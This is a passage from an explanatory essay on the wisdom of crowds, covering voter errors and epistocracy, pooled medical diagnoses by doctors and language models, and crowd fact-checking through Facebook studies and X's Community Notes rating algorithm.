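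It also requires that voters' errors not lean the same way. Caplan compared economists with the general public, using a 1996 survey about the American economy. The public was more pessimistic, and more suspicious of markets and of dealings with foreigners. Much of the gap remained after he adjusted for things like income and party, so he concluded that it didn't come from economists being rich or right-wing. He argues that because a single vote almost never decides an election, voters lose nothing by holding comfortable but mistaken beliefs. Landemore questions whether economists' views are the right standard, and expects public debate to correct some errors. Caplan's evidence is hard to dismiss on questions where economists of all parties agree, but it has much less bearing on the many political questions outside economics.

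Landemore's argument also depends on the variety in a large group making up for its lower average ability, and she uses the Hong-Page theorem to support this. Brennan replies that most voters know little about politics, and that many support a party as they would a football team. The theorem is weak support in any case, because voters in an election don't build on each other's partial solutions as the problem-solvers in the theorem do. A parliament or a citizens' assembly is closer to what the theorem describes, and Landemore gives deliberation much of the credit for good decisions.

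Finally, it must be hard to find a smaller group that would do better. Brennan suggests giving more political power to people who know more, perhaps through an exam. Suppose that 20% of voters are well informed and right 70% of the time, while the rest are right 45% of the time. The average is 50%, so a large election would be right about half the time, but the informed 20% voting alone would almost always be right. An exam helps only if the people who pass don't share a bias and want what is good for everyone else. They would probably be richer and better educated than average, and could vote for policies that suit them. Whoever writes the exam would also have a strong interest in who passes.

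### Pooling doctors' diagnoses

Pooled judgements are easier to test in medicine, where nearly everyone wants the same outcome and the right answer often emerges later. In *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023) used 1,333 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, with ten people's answers to each. On this website, doctors and medical students read descriptions of patients and type in one or more possible diagnoses, in order.

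A program used a medical dictionary to match different names for the same condition. Each person's first choice earned 1 point, their second 1/2, their third 1/3, and so on. If one person listed sleep apnoea first and another listed it second, it scored 1.5 points. The correct diagnosis was in the top three of one person's list 46% of the time, and in the top three of ten people's combined list 76%.

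Listing the correct diagnosis in the top three is easier than ranking it first. Some people gave only one diagnosis, so the combined list also had more chances to include the correct one. But accuracy rose with group size even when only the first-ranked diagnosis counted, and it rose in every medical specialty the researchers examined.

In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (2019), Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues had already found in data from the same website that groups as small as two were more accurate than individual doctors, and that groups of non-specialists were more accurate than single specialists. However, Kurvers and colleagues point out that the people marking the answers merged different names for the correct diagnosis but not for wrong ones, which favoured the correct diagnosis.

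A group of doctors doesn't always diagnose more accurately than its best member. *Diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, summarises an earlier study of more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by over 140 doctors, in which groups outperformed their best member only when the doctors were similarly accurate. If three doctors make independent errors and are right 80%, 75% and 75% of the time, their majority vote is right 86% of the time. With accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, the majority is right 87% of the time, so patients would do better to trust the best doctor. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same pattern in X-rays of the lower spine, and recommends pooling judgements when nobody knows how accurate the individual readers are.

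Even when doctors agree on the aim, choosing how to combine their opinions involves a value judgement. Suppose 10 women in 1,000 have breast cancer, and each radiologist spots 80% of cancers and wrongly recalls 10% of healthy women for more tests. Suppose also that the radiologists' errors are independent.

| Who must vote for a recall | Cancers found, out of 10 | Healthy women recalled, out of 990 |
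|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, working alone | 8.0 | 99 |
| Both of two | 6.4 | 10 |
| Either of two | 9.6 | 188 |
| At least two of three | 9.0 | 28 |

The majority of three finds more cancers than one radiologist and leads to fewer unnecessary recalls. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, found the same kind of improvement when they pooled real readings of mammograms. But choosing between the majority of three and "either of two" means deciding how many unnecessary recalls are worth accepting to find one more cancer, and more data on the radiologists can't settle that question.

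Newer work adds language models to the group. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined physicians' answers to 2,133 cases with those of five models from 2023 and 2024, giving more weight to the more accurate sources. The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians, but mixed groups did better still. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time.

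This seems to conflict with the six sets of decisions in which Berger and colleagues found the machine more accurate alone. The weights may partly explain the difference, because their procedure lets two people overrule a machine that is more accurate than either of them. Language models have also improved a great deal since 2024. Physicians have fewer mistakes to correct when the models miss fewer diagnoses, so the benefit that Zöller and colleagues measured may be smaller now.

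### Crowds as fact-checkers

Checking the news involves all these difficulties, because people disagree about politics and may want a false story to spread. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested a crowd under favourable conditions. Facebook supplied articles that its systems had flagged for checking. The researchers chose 207 of them and asked 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of 20 articles each, based on only the headline and opening sentence. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article.

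All three professionals agreed on an article's category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time, and the average correlation between two professionals' ratings was 0.62. The average rating of eight laypeople, split equally between Democrats and Republicans and shown the publisher's name, had a correlation of 0.58 with the professionals' average. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66. Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd can match the fact-checkers, at about 90 cents an article for a crowd of ten.

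This comparison makes the crowd look slightly better than it was. Averaging three professionals' ratings removes some of their individual errors, so anyone's ratings will tend to agree better with the average than with one professional. A fourth professional who agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with each other would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average. The 22 laypeople fell just short of that standard, which is still impressive given that they spent about 36 seconds on each article.

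*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) was less encouraging, concluding that ordinary users can't identify false and misleading news in real time as effectively as professionals. Timing may explain some of the difference from Allen and colleagues' results, which they warn might not hold while the facts of a story are still changing.

Community Notes, the system on the social network X, works in a less controlled setting. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers choose which notes to rate. X then fits this formula to all the ratings:

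rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The formula attributes a note's high ratings to a shared viewpoint if only one political side likes it, and to helpfulness if both sides do. X publishes a note if its helpfulness score reaches 0.40 and its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to some further checks. Unlike a plain average, this method gives a large one-sided group little power to publish a note by itself.

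The system is careful but slow. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, reports that X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. One reason is that the formula effectively starts every note with about nine ratings of zero. A note whose ratings average 0.5, after adjusting for raters' leniency and viewpoint, needs 36 of them to reach the 0.40 required for publication. Many notes never get that many ratings.

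The notes that do appear seem to be good. According to Laprevotte, medical professionals judged 98% of a set of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Readers also seem to believe notes as readily as expert fact-checks. Vu and Saling (2026), in *Trust the crowd*, showed 102 people false claims about homelessness. Notes in the style of X's lowered average belief in the claims from 55% to 47%, and expert fact-checks lowered it from 55% to 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the researchers made sure everyone saw a correction, which X can't do.

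Dishonest raters are a bigger worry on X than in the experiment by Allen and colleagues, who chose both the raters and the articles. If a platform invites raters at random, a political group can't easily send its members to one article, and the two sides' biases may roughly cancel. Volunteers, however, can choose what they rate. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. When about 12% of raters always marked down the notes they found helpful, the algorithm published no helpful notes. X removes raters who often disagree with the final verdicts, but at that share the dishonest raters were shaping the verdicts. Even when every simulated rater was honest, the algorithm left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished if ratings were as thinly spread as they are on X.

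A balance between two sides may also be harder to find outside the United States. Allen and colleagues point out that Democrats and Republicans are about equally numerous, and that elsewhere a majority might certify falsehoods about a minority. Meta, which owns Facebook, has adopted a similar system in the United States and asked its Oversight Board about extending it abroad. The board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warns against doing so in some circumstances, including under repressive governments and during conflicts.

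Waiting for more ratings protects a note's verdict from a handful of colluding raters, but it also gives the false post more time to spread. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those behind several notes that X has already published, provided that one more hostile rating wouldn't change the result. Applied to 857,256 past notes, the rule would have published 35,945 that X did not, and raters found these about as helpful as the ones that only X published. For notes that both the rule and X would publish, the rule was typically 0.9 hours faster, a small gain compared with the average delay of 26 hours.
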